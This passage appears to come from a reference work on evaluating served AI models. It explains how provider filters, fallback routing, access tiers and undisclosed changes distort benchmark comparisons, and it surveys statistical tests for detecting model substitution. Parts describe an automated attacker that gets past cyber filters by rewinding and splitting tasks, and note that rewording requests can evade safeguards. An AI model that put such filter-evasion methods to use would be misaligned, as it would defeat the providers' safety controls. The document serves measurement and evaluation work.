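The BridgeBench scores alone don't show that Anthropic made Fable 5 worse at debugging, because nine of the 12 tasks in July produced no score for Fable 5's own work. The result is consistent with Fable 5 still scoring 86.2 without the new filter. If the weights had deteriorated, its professional work in APEX-Agents would probably have suffered too.

People who used Fable 5 to debug software got worse results than before. A company choosing a debugging tool in July had good reason to care about the lower scores, even if the model's underlying capability hadn't changed.

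Since the June model already had filters, the difference between June and July shows only what the new classifier added.

### What it means to reproduce a score

Scientists usually trust a result more if someone else can reproduce it. For a served model, that could mean any of the following:

- **Exact rerun:** testing the same weights, filters, permissions and settings again. The score should match, apart from chance.
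- **Repeated procedure:** running the same tasks and scripts on whatever the provider now serves under the same name.
- **Same conclusion:** finding that the original claim still holds, even if the score has changed.

Mercor's July test repeated the June procedure, but the public could no longer rerun the June test exactly because ordinary customers can't request the previous month's filter. The original Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about three days, so every outside score for it comes from those days or from early access.

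Only some of Mercor's June conclusions held up in July. Fable 5 still ranked first on APEX-SWE, but its lead over Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 20 points to 9.5. Mercor had also reported in June that Fable 5 was the only model it had tested that did better on Observability than on Integration. In July, Fable 5 did worse on Observability than on Integration, like every other model. A researcher who wrote in June that the model was unusually good at diagnosis would have failed to confirm it in July, even if the weights were identical.

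A model's score can change even under a pinned name, meaning a version identifier that the provider undertakes to keep tied to the same weights. A Japanese developer's essay, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, examines whether Anthropic had "nerfed" (secretly weakened) Opus 4.8 after the Fable suspension. The developer had noticed the model's answers get worse for a while in mid-June and then recover. From Anthropic's documentation, the developer judged it hard to argue that the company had changed the weights behind the existing identifier. But other things could change while the identifier stayed the same, including the serving infrastructure, the claude.ai system prompt, the effort setting, the fallback rules and the version of Claude Code. One user's impressions are weak evidence that anything did change.

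A filter change can also raise a score. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August, so an evaluator who ran the same biology benchmark in June and September could have seen a higher score in September without any further training of the model.

If an evaluator loses a permission, its script may still run with the same model name. The model then answers under standard safeguards, so the new score applies to a different access tier. Another organization that still has the permission could repeat the original test exactly, as long as the provider hasn't changed anything else.

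A suspended model can't be retested. *Frontier Bakeoff*, a developer's comparison of four cloud models, describes a run that finished at about 2 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The government issued its directive at about 5:21 p.m. For the next 19 days, the developer could recheck the saved answers for marking errors but couldn't get new ones from Fable 5.

| What changed | Exact rerun | Repeated procedure | Same conclusion |
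|---|---|---|---|
| The filter, under a pinned model name | Impossible unless the provider brings back the old filter | Possible, but the score may rise or fall | May hold for a ranking and fail for a particular subject |
| The evaluator's permission | Possible only for someone who still has it | Possible, but on a lower access tier | Needs an evaluator with the original permission, or other evidence |
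| The whole model, through suspension | Impossible while the suspension lasts | Impossible while the suspension lasts | Depends on saved answers and earlier tests by others |

### The 2023 argument about ChatGPT

People were arguing about changes in closed models well before providers offered different filters to different customers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about as good as guessing. On easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Some headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider.

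Formatting caused most of the programming result. The June version of GPT-4 put Markdown marks around its code, so the testing site couldn't run it. With the extra text removed by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 70% in June, up from 52% in March, so its code had improved.

In their AI as Normal Technology essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured behaviour rather than capability. A model gains most of its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. They regularly adjust the model afterwards, which can change how it responds to a given prompt without removing its abilities.

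Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the mathematics test, which used 500 numbers, all prime, in the first version of the study. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Because the original test included only primes, this change in the model's usual guess had looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

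Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses equal numbers of primes and composites and still reports the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, so the March model could identify many of them from the last digit.

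The revised results still support the distinction between behaviour and capability. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step, which the March version did, but the June version usually gave a one-word answer. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6%. Its gain from writing out its reasoning was therefore about three-quarters the size of the drop between March and June.

The same kind of effect made the June model look better on another test, which required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In March, GPT-4 had found some of the right answers but written them in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read.

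James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated that they saw no evidence of lost capability, and added that users might need slightly different prompts to bring out the same capabilities. They acknowledged in their essay that a developer whose product had stopped working still had a problem to fix.

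OpenAI offered both versions of GPT-4 under separate names for some months, so the 2023 researchers and anyone else could run them side by side. Mercor couldn't make the same kind of comparison in July 2026 because Anthropic didn't offer the June-filter and July-filter versions of the public Fable 5 at the same time. Changing the prompt also helps less with a filter, because a customer who rewords requests to get past a safeguard may be breaking the provider's rules.

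### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Anthropic told its customers about the July classifier. When a provider doesn't disclose a change, an evaluator can find it only by comparing answers from different periods.

#### Fixed questions and repeated runs

The simplest way to detect a change is to ask the same questions at regular intervals. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with questions from 21 language benchmarks, asking ChatGPT some every month and others every day. Comparing results from two dates months apart can show that something changed, but frequent tests can also narrow down when it happened.

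A model's scores on a test are comparable over time only if the questions stay the same. In April 2026, BridgeMind AI claimed that Anthropic had nerfed Claude Opus 4.6, after its score on BridgeBench's hallucination test fell from 83.3% to 68.3% and its rank from second to tenth. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft checked the two runs. The first had six tasks and the second had 30, and results on the six shared tasks had barely changed. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, describes the remaining difference as within the model's normal variability.

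An evaluator can measure this variability by running the same version twice, as Chen and colleagues did with a survey of opinion questions. Two runs of the March GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of the answers, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would produce.

Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average score hides. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by about 4 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

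Repeated runs also let an evaluator estimate the smallest change they can detect. Suppose a set of debugging tasks gives 200 independent attempts per month. If the pass rate falls from 70% to 50%, as Fable 5's Observability score roughly did, the drop is about four times its standard error. A fall from 70% to 68% is less than half its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance variation. Testing more often doesn't solve this by itself, because an evaluator who tests every day with a warning threshold that chance alone would cross 5% of the time will get about 18 false alarms a year.

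If a filter marks what it blocks, counting the blocks is a more sensitive way to detect a change in filtering than comparing scores. On 100 fixed tasks, a rise from zero blocks to six is easy to notice in the logs, but its effect on the pass rate could be mistaken for random variation.

#### Testing whether two endpoints give the same answers

A change may also affect how a model writes without affecting its score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. It compares two collections of answers and estimates whether they could have come from the same source. An endpoint here means an address where a provider serves a model. The test works like this:

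1. The evaluator chooses a set of prompts and fixes the settings. Gao and colleagues' main experiment used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each for up to 50 tokens.
2. The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model running on the evaluator's own computer.
3. The evaluator collects the same number of answers from the endpoint under test.
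4. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. This count is the pair's similarity.
5. The program calculates the average similarity within the reference answers (A), within the endpoint's answers (B), and between the two groups (C). The test statistic is A + B − 2C.
6. The program shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic. If the real value is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the evaluator concludes that the sources differ.

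If both groups come from the same source, answers should be about as similar between the groups as within them, so the statistic should be near zero. Suppose answers match in 12 positions on average within each group but in only 10 between the groups. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. The shuffling shows how often a value that large would arise by chance. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

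A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of a model, using an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each source. Some of these versions stored their weights less precisely, which saves money, and others added a hidden watermark to their text. When a different model answered every request, the test detected it every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where the power was around 75%.

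Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. A detected difference doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. On programming problems, the size of the test statistic was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

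Fable 5's weights aren't public, so an outside evaluator can't run a reference copy. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing new answers with ones the evaluator collected earlier from the same endpoint. That works only if someone saved enough answers before the change. An evaluator who started in July could no longer collect them from the June version.

Later methods collect different evidence. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares one answer per prompt from the endpoint with typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The test checks whether the endpoint's answer ranks among the local ones as another answer from the same model would. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint models using questions at the edge of their knowledge. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms on 16 endpoints serving the advertised model.

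#### Why a test can miss a filter that rarely fires

These tests work best when another model answers every request. If a filter sends only a small share of requests to a fallback model, the evidence is much weaker because most answers still come from the original model.

If another model answers a randomly chosen share r of the requests, the average properties of the answers shift by r times the full difference between the two models. Gao and colleagues' statistic measures the square of this shift, so it is r² times as large as it would be if the other model answered every request. With 10% of answers replaced, the statistic is only 1% as large, and the evaluator needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the replacement.

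Partial replacement has been hard to detect in experiments. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a Llama model with answers from a lower-precision copy of it. When the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag answers from the original model alone. A switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would probably be easier to detect because they are different models, but the signal would still be weaker if only a small share of the answers came from Opus 4.8.

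A method designed to detect partial replacement does better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first allows for ordinary differences in a provider's settings, which affect all the answers, and then counts the individual answers that still look odd. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced, the method detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Versions of Gao and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' tests, adjusted to tolerate the same differences, detected nothing in the comparisons with 10% of answers replaced. On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, the new method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time.

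Even so, the test raised an alarm only 7% of the time in one combination, where the previous release of the same model supplied a quarter of the answers. The test also needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or on OpenAI's closed models.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, avoid this requirement by asking models for random numbers and strings. Models produce biased output when asked for randomness, and the biases differ from model to model. The method needs only the text of the answers and a trusted endpoint for comparison. When another model answered 30% of the requests, the method detected the change 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers only pairs of models that earlier trials had shown to be distinguishable. For such pairs, halving the replaced share roughly doubles the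 number of requests needed.

All of these calculations assume that the provider replaces answers at random, but a cybersecurity filter chooses them by content. A request to continue a Wikipedia paragraph or produce a random digit would not normally trigger it. If an evaluator had run either test on Fable 5 in June and again in July, it would probably have found no change, however many requests it sent. That result would have been correct for those prompts but irrelevant to the 19-point fall in Observability.

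An evaluator looking for a filter change therefore has to use prompts that the filter might stop. Gao and colleagues designed their test to let users choose their own prompts, so an evaluator could run it separately on debugging, biology and ordinary writing. A change limited to debugging would then affect a large share of the debugging sample instead of a tiny share of a mixed one.

The same applies to counting visible blocks. If a filter stops 1% of the requests in a sample, an evaluator needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one block. At 0.03%, Anthropic's estimate for its hidden June limit, the evaluator needs about 10,000. That limit produced no visible blocks, and comparing answers over time wouldn't have revealed it either, because it was in place from Fable 5's first day.

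A dishonest provider could also recognize a known test and answer it with the genuine model while giving other customers a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion and conclude that no software test available to outsiders reliably defeats it. They suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove to a customer which program and weights are running. In their trial with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the server's output by less than 3%. The provider has to agree to install the system, and the proof would reveal a changed filter only if it covered the filter as well as the model.

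## Comparisons between models tested under different permissions

Providers filter cybersecurity and biology more heavily than other subjects, so mismatched permissions distort comparisons most in these two fields. The conclusion can still hold if the filtered model scored higher despite the filter, since removing the filter would normally widen its lead. If the unfiltered model scored higher, the filter may be the only reason.

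This reasoning works when blocked tasks are counted as failures or passed to a weaker model, but not when the score covers only answered tasks, because a filter can raise that score by removing hard tasks.

### Mixed configurations in a launch table

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 summarizes their abilities in a table with 26 rows of scores. Four rows give scores for both models, 15 for only Mythos 5 and seven for only Fable 5. Mythos 5 scores higher in three of the four shared rows and ties in the other, so Anthropic didn't simply report the higher score. But most rows show only Mythos 5, the model without safeguards, which ordinary customers couldn't use.

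The choice of which model's score to report doesn't depend on the subject either. On Harvey's legal benchmark, the table gives Mythos 5's score for the public tasks (16.9%) and Fable 5's for a held-out set (13.3%). The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that Fable 5's filters lowered its score. Two days after publication, Anthropic also had to correct "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, including the one on the coding benchmark FrontierCode.

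Anthropic took most of the rival models' scores from their developers' system cards or from public leaderboards, and the table doesn't list the permissions used in those tests. So in nine of the 15 rows that show only Mythos 5, an unfiltered Claude model appears beside rivals whose filters may have been on. The other six rows have no rival scores.

Some leads are large enough that differences in permissions would not change the ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, 9% of the questions fell back. Even if fallbacks lowered Mythos 5's score by nine points, it would still lead by more than five.

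Mythos 5's lead on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, is much less secure. It scored 28.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.1%, a difference of about one challenge. Physics questions should rarely trigger a filter, but a couple of blocked answers could put Fable 5 behind GPT-5.5.

Fable 5's filters and fallback don't explain its lead over GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode, where it scored 29.3% on the hardest part against GPT-5.5's 5.7%. The filters more likely lowered Fable 5's score than raised it, and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, scored only 13.4% by itself.

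The table lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from a run with OpenAI's own Codex software. Anthropic reported 83% for GPT-5.5, and the leaderboard's maintainer reported 81%. The table therefore uses the highest of the three available scores, which gives Fable 5 its smallest lead, 0.9 points, or about four of its 445 attempts.

### The chart in which Fable 5 makes no progress

The launch announcement includes a chart of hacking tests on which Fable 5 makes no progress. For these tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't try to get around the filters. The chart therefore shows how well the filters stop straightforward requests.

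The system card describes the same model with fallback on. The filters were triggered so consistently in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic considered Fable 5's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and reported no separate scores for it. It is therefore accurate to say either that Fable 5 scores zero on hacking tests with fallback off or that it scores about as well as Opus 4.8 with fallback on.

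The cost of falling back to Opus 4.8 varies greatly between tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known vulnerabilities | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| ExploitBench: average stages of an attack completed, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

If all of a Fable 5 user's requests went to Opus 4.8, the user would score less than 6 points below Mythos 5 on CyberGym but almost 80 points below it on the Firefox test. An ordinary account might score even lower, because Opus 4.8 has its own cybersecurity filters on by default, and Anthropic turned them off for at least the ExploitBench test.

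Whether a model scores zero also depends on how the evaluator treats unfinished work. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. An evaluator who gives credit for stages completed before the flag could record some progress.

In a separate test, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to complete simple hacking tasks with each model. The attacker could rewind after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under default filters and 5% with Fable 5. Fallback was probably off for Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 would otherwise have answered many of the blocked requests.

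These results support Anthropic's conclusion that an ordinary Fable 5 account gave users little hacking ability beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered.

### Government tests of hacking ability

#### The UK institute on GPT-5.5 and the Mythos models

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that came before Mythos 5. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Before these two models, time horizons in cybersecurity had been doubling every 4.7 months. Both models were well above that trend.

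UK AISI doesn't say in this post whether OpenAI's filters were on, but the scores limit how much the filters could have mattered. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, and also at the sixth once UK AISI removed a cap on how much text the model could process. It could not have done this if a filter had often blocked these tasks. Any blocking of the shorter tasks would have lowered GPT-5.5's time horizon, so the finding that it beat the trend holds whether or not the filters were on.

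The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is weaker. UK AISI also had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. If OpenAI's filters were on, they could also explain some of the gap.

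The checkpoint (the version of the weights saved at a particular point in training) also mattered. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one customers received. That checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, so some people concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Results labeled "Mythos Preview" therefore came from different weights, in addition to any difference in filters.

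Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that neither company offered its model's hacking abilities to everyone. Only around 40 organizations had access to Mythos at the time. The two models' scores were therefore a poor guide to what the public could do with either.

UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release in June. Anthropic says the cybersecurity capability results in the system card come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off, which appears to include UK AISI's results. On expert-level tasks, Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5, which UK AISI called the strongest fully public model it had tested. The summary doesn't include GPT-5.5's permissions. If OpenAI's filters were on, they account for part of Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5.

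The comparison with Mythos Preview has a different weakness. Mythos 5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, but it never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10. UK AISI had only early checkpoints of Mythos 5, so the released model might have done better.

#### American and Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, is more explicit about filters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with downloadable weights to leading American ones. CAISI used different permissions for different questions:

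- To measure capability, it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their "system-level safeguards" off. These are roughly what this reference calls provider-side filters.
- To measure safeguards, it tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two older Claude models with the filters that the public gets.
- It left every model's own refusal training in place throughout.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

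GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, well behind Opus 4.8 (38.1%), GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Mythos Preview (57.2%). All of the models ran without provider-side filters, so this is close to a comparison of their weights. The American models could still refuse tasks themselves, so the remaining bias probably favours GLM-5.2 and is unlikely to explain their lead.

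GPT-5.5's small lead over Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's system card has them in the opposite order on the same benchmark. Its main percentages combine three attempts at each task, so they aren't directly comparable with CAISI's. Dividing Anthropic's average number of completed stages by 16 probably gives a closer match:

| Model | ExploitBench score from Anthropic's averages | CAISI's score |
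|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 61.9% | 57.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The Claude models' scores differ by less than 5 points between the two sources, in opposite directions. GPT-5.5's score is 13 points higher in CAISI's test, enough to put it ahead of Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's filters could explain this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic ran all the Claude models for the benchmark's leaderboard in May, so someone else must have run GPT-5.5. If Anthropic's system card took its GPT-5.5 figure from the leaderboard, the card may compare Claude without filters to GPT-5.5 with them. Anthropic warns that its unfiltered results may not be comparable with leaderboard results for models tested as their vendors deploy them. But CAISI also rebuilt the benchmark's software and may have used different reasoning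 settings, so filters aren't the only possible cause.

Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench in both sources, but the order of the other two models remains uncertain. GPT-5.5 outscored Mythos Preview on at least one test with filters off, CAISI's set of 285 hacking puzzles, by 70.5% to 65.6%.

In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to become public. They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) confirms that the American closed models again ran without system-level safeguards.

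Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in this comparison, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. A filter on Kimi K3 is unlikely to explain gaps this large, since its safeguards let the attacks proceed.

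CAISI's safeguard tests are more relevant to someone without special access. With public filters on, CAISI counted how many messages each model completed on ten ExploitBench tasks before it was blocked or refused. GLM-5.2 never refused. A less capable model that keeps working for all 300 messages may help an attacker more than a more capable one that stops early.

### A ranking that includes refusals

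Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, ranks models tested under different permissions together in its Cyber Weapon Index. The index averages two scores, one for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software and one for carrying out an attack on a test network. In the October update, Booz Allen (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused attack tasks where its testers lacked privileged accounts or the provider didn't offer them. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk but also claims that all models faced "identical conditions".

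The models were tested under different permissions, even if the prompts and network were identical. If a refused attack scores zero, a model that refuses can't score more than 50 out of 100 overall, however capable it is. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that runs on the user's own computer, scored 70 for carrying out attacks. A model that refused would have to score 70 points higher than GLM-5.3-Flash at finding vulnerabilities to match its overall score.

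Readers therefore can't use the ranking to decide whether Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 is less capable than GLM-5.3-Flash. The broader finding, that American models hold the top five places, is more reliable. Refusals by these models could only have lowered their rank, so filters don't explain why they lead.

### The gap between open and closed models

A person who downloads a model's weights can run it without provider filters. The model may still refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. When an evaluator compares open and closed models, the open model therefore has no provider filters, and the result depends partly on how the closed model's filters were set for the test.

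UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the seven-month estimate as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on.

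The open models' safeguards barely affected the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so UK AISI tried again. The post doesn't say which filters were on for the closed models.

Filters that lower closed models' scores would make open models seem less far behind than they are. Suppose the best closed model would score 40 in January, 50 in April and 60 in July without filters, and an open model scores 50 in October. The open model is six months behind. If filters take 10 points off the closed models' scores from April onwards, the best closed model doesn't score 50 until July, and the open model appears to be only three months behind.

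This error is probably small for GLM-5.2, because Anthropic says that Opus 4.6, one of the models GLM-5.2 matched, has no blocking cybersecurity safeguards. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to Opus 4.6's, which supports the four-month estimate.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines many hacking benchmarks. Those closed models date from April 2026 at the latest, around the time Anthropic began its Cyber Verification Program, so some may already have had filters that would affect their scores.

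The index Epoch AI built in June shows how different permissions can affect such an estimate. Epoch AI collected published scores from about fifteen benchmarks, including figures from UK AISI, developers' system cards and public leaderboards. It corrected for faulty tasks, for example by treating 95% as a perfect score on one benchmark because about 5% of the descriptions were too vague. Its notes on the benchmarks list no correction for refusals or access tiers, though they include a result for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only approved customers could use.

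If Epoch AI used the same approach in October, the index combined unfiltered scores from developers, scores from a verified-access model, and leaderboard scores that filters may have lowered. Blocked tasks would then make the closed models look weaker than they are, so the true capability gap would be somewhat longer than six to seven months.

Other errors can make the gap look too long rather than too short. UK AISI thought its tests probably underestimated open models slightly because it hadn't tried to get the best performance out of them. Nobody has measured these errors well enough to say which is larger.

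Z.ai makes a stronger claim on its page for *GLM-5.3*, calling the model state of the art at finding vulnerabilities on CyberGym. But Epoch AI suspected in June that the benchmark was essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already scored about as high as they could. First place on CyberGym would therefore reveal little about the overall gap, even if every closed model had run without filters.

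The gap in delivered performance could be much smaller, or even favour the open model. A closed model may be half a year ahead, but an attacker with an ordinary account gains little from that lead if filters block most of the work. Open models have fewer barriers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

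### Biology

Model rankings on science benchmarks can also change with permissions. On GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2. Vals AI measured 55.56% for Fable 5, counting refusals as failures, while Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.2 is therefore about 36 points ahead of the new Claude using Vals AI's score, or about 3 points behind using Anthropic's. The larger gap comes mostly from the filter, and the smaller one is only slightly more than CAISI's standard error of 2 points.

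Anthropic's launch announcement mixed the two configurations in its claims about biology. It listed scientific research among the areas where Fable 5 performed exceptionally, but the biology projects it described, including protein design and a week of largely independent genomics work, all used Mythos 5. Anthropic's scientists, who didn't know which model had written each hypothesis, preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

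On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Opus 4.8 was answering most of Fable 5's biology requests at the time, so its score was the better guide to what a Fable 5 customer could expect.

#### LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1

The biology software company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on the day of its release and compared it with Opus 5. LatchBio doesn't say which access tier it used, but the many refusals suggest an ordinary account with fallback off. Both models had filters, but Fable 5.1's were stricter.

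The main finding across 10,552 runs was that Fable 5.1 often refused. It refused every long task and nearly every task on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. On the TxBench-PP benchmark, it answered 7 of 100 tasks.

Seven answers are too few to estimate a score. Even if Fable 5.1 had got all seven right, its true pass rate on tasks of that kind could be as low as 65%. The result would also reveal almost nothing about the other 93 tasks, because the filter didn't select tasks at random. LatchBio recognized the problem and decided not to compare the two models' abilities numerically.

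The refusals followed the subject of the task:

| Kind of task | How Fable 5.1 responded |
|---|---|
| Pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity or bacteria resist drugs | Almost always refused |
| Interpreting human genomes, such as how variants affect the response to a drug | Among the lower-risk areas also refused |
| Writing analysis methods, such as choosing a statistical test | Seldom refused |
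| Model organisms, such as zebrafish and mice | Never refused |

A laboratory that studies mice could therefore find Fable 5.1 useful while a hospital genetics team found it unusable.

On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, probably because a filter had blocked the request itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically once it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these late refusals, the model had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. The file's contents may have triggered the filter, since Anthropic's filters also check files the model reads.

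LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model so that a late refusal doesn't lose earlier progress, although the score would then blend the results of both models.

The software used to run the model also affected refusal rates. Fable 5.1 refused more often in a tool called Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark LatchBio tested. On SpatialBench-Verified, it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. An evaluator who ran both models in Pi would therefore get a different comparison from one who ran both in Claude Code, even with the same account.

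When Fable 5.1 did answer, LatchBio saw better reasoning from it than from Opus 5. In one task, several tools gave different counts of deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only the deletions that at least two tools had found, while Opus 5 counted all of them and got far too many. In another task, the samples came from the same people at different times. Fable 5.1 allowed for this, but Opus 5 treated the samples as independent and got the answer wrong.

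LatchBio chose these examples to illustrate the improvement, so they show that Fable 5.1 can avoid some of Opus 5's mistakes but not how often it does. The evidence for how heavily Fable 5.1's filters restricted biology on launch day is much stronger, because it comes from thousands of runs.

In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The test had public filters on and didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it can't show that GLM-5.2 knows more biology.

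### Which way the bias runs

Suppose two models would each pass 80% of a benchmark without filters, and each provider's filter blocks a random fifth of the tasks. Each model then passes 64% of the benchmark by itself. If one provider's fallback model passes half of the blocked tasks, that provider gets a blended score of 74%. The other provider returns errors, which the evaluator counts as failures, so its model stays at 64%. The ten-point lead comes entirely from the fallback. An equally able model with no filter would score 80%, so the blended score would be six points too low for a fair comparison with it.

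Verified access gives a model an advantage only where the program relaxes a filter and the model's training doesn't make it refuse anyway. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the model's training still led it to refuse most requests for advanced hacking.

| Pairing | Usual direction of bias | When it can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered against unfiltered | Favours the unfiltered model | An answered-only score can favour the filtered model if its filter removes hard tasks |
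| Blended against a single model | Favours the blended score if the rival's blocked tasks count as failures | A blended score is too low against an unfiltered rival if the fallback model is weaker than the requested one |
| Verified against default | Favours the verified account in the subjects its program covers | There may be no advantage if the model still refuses, and a specialist model may do worse on some tasks |

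## Which evaluators get which access

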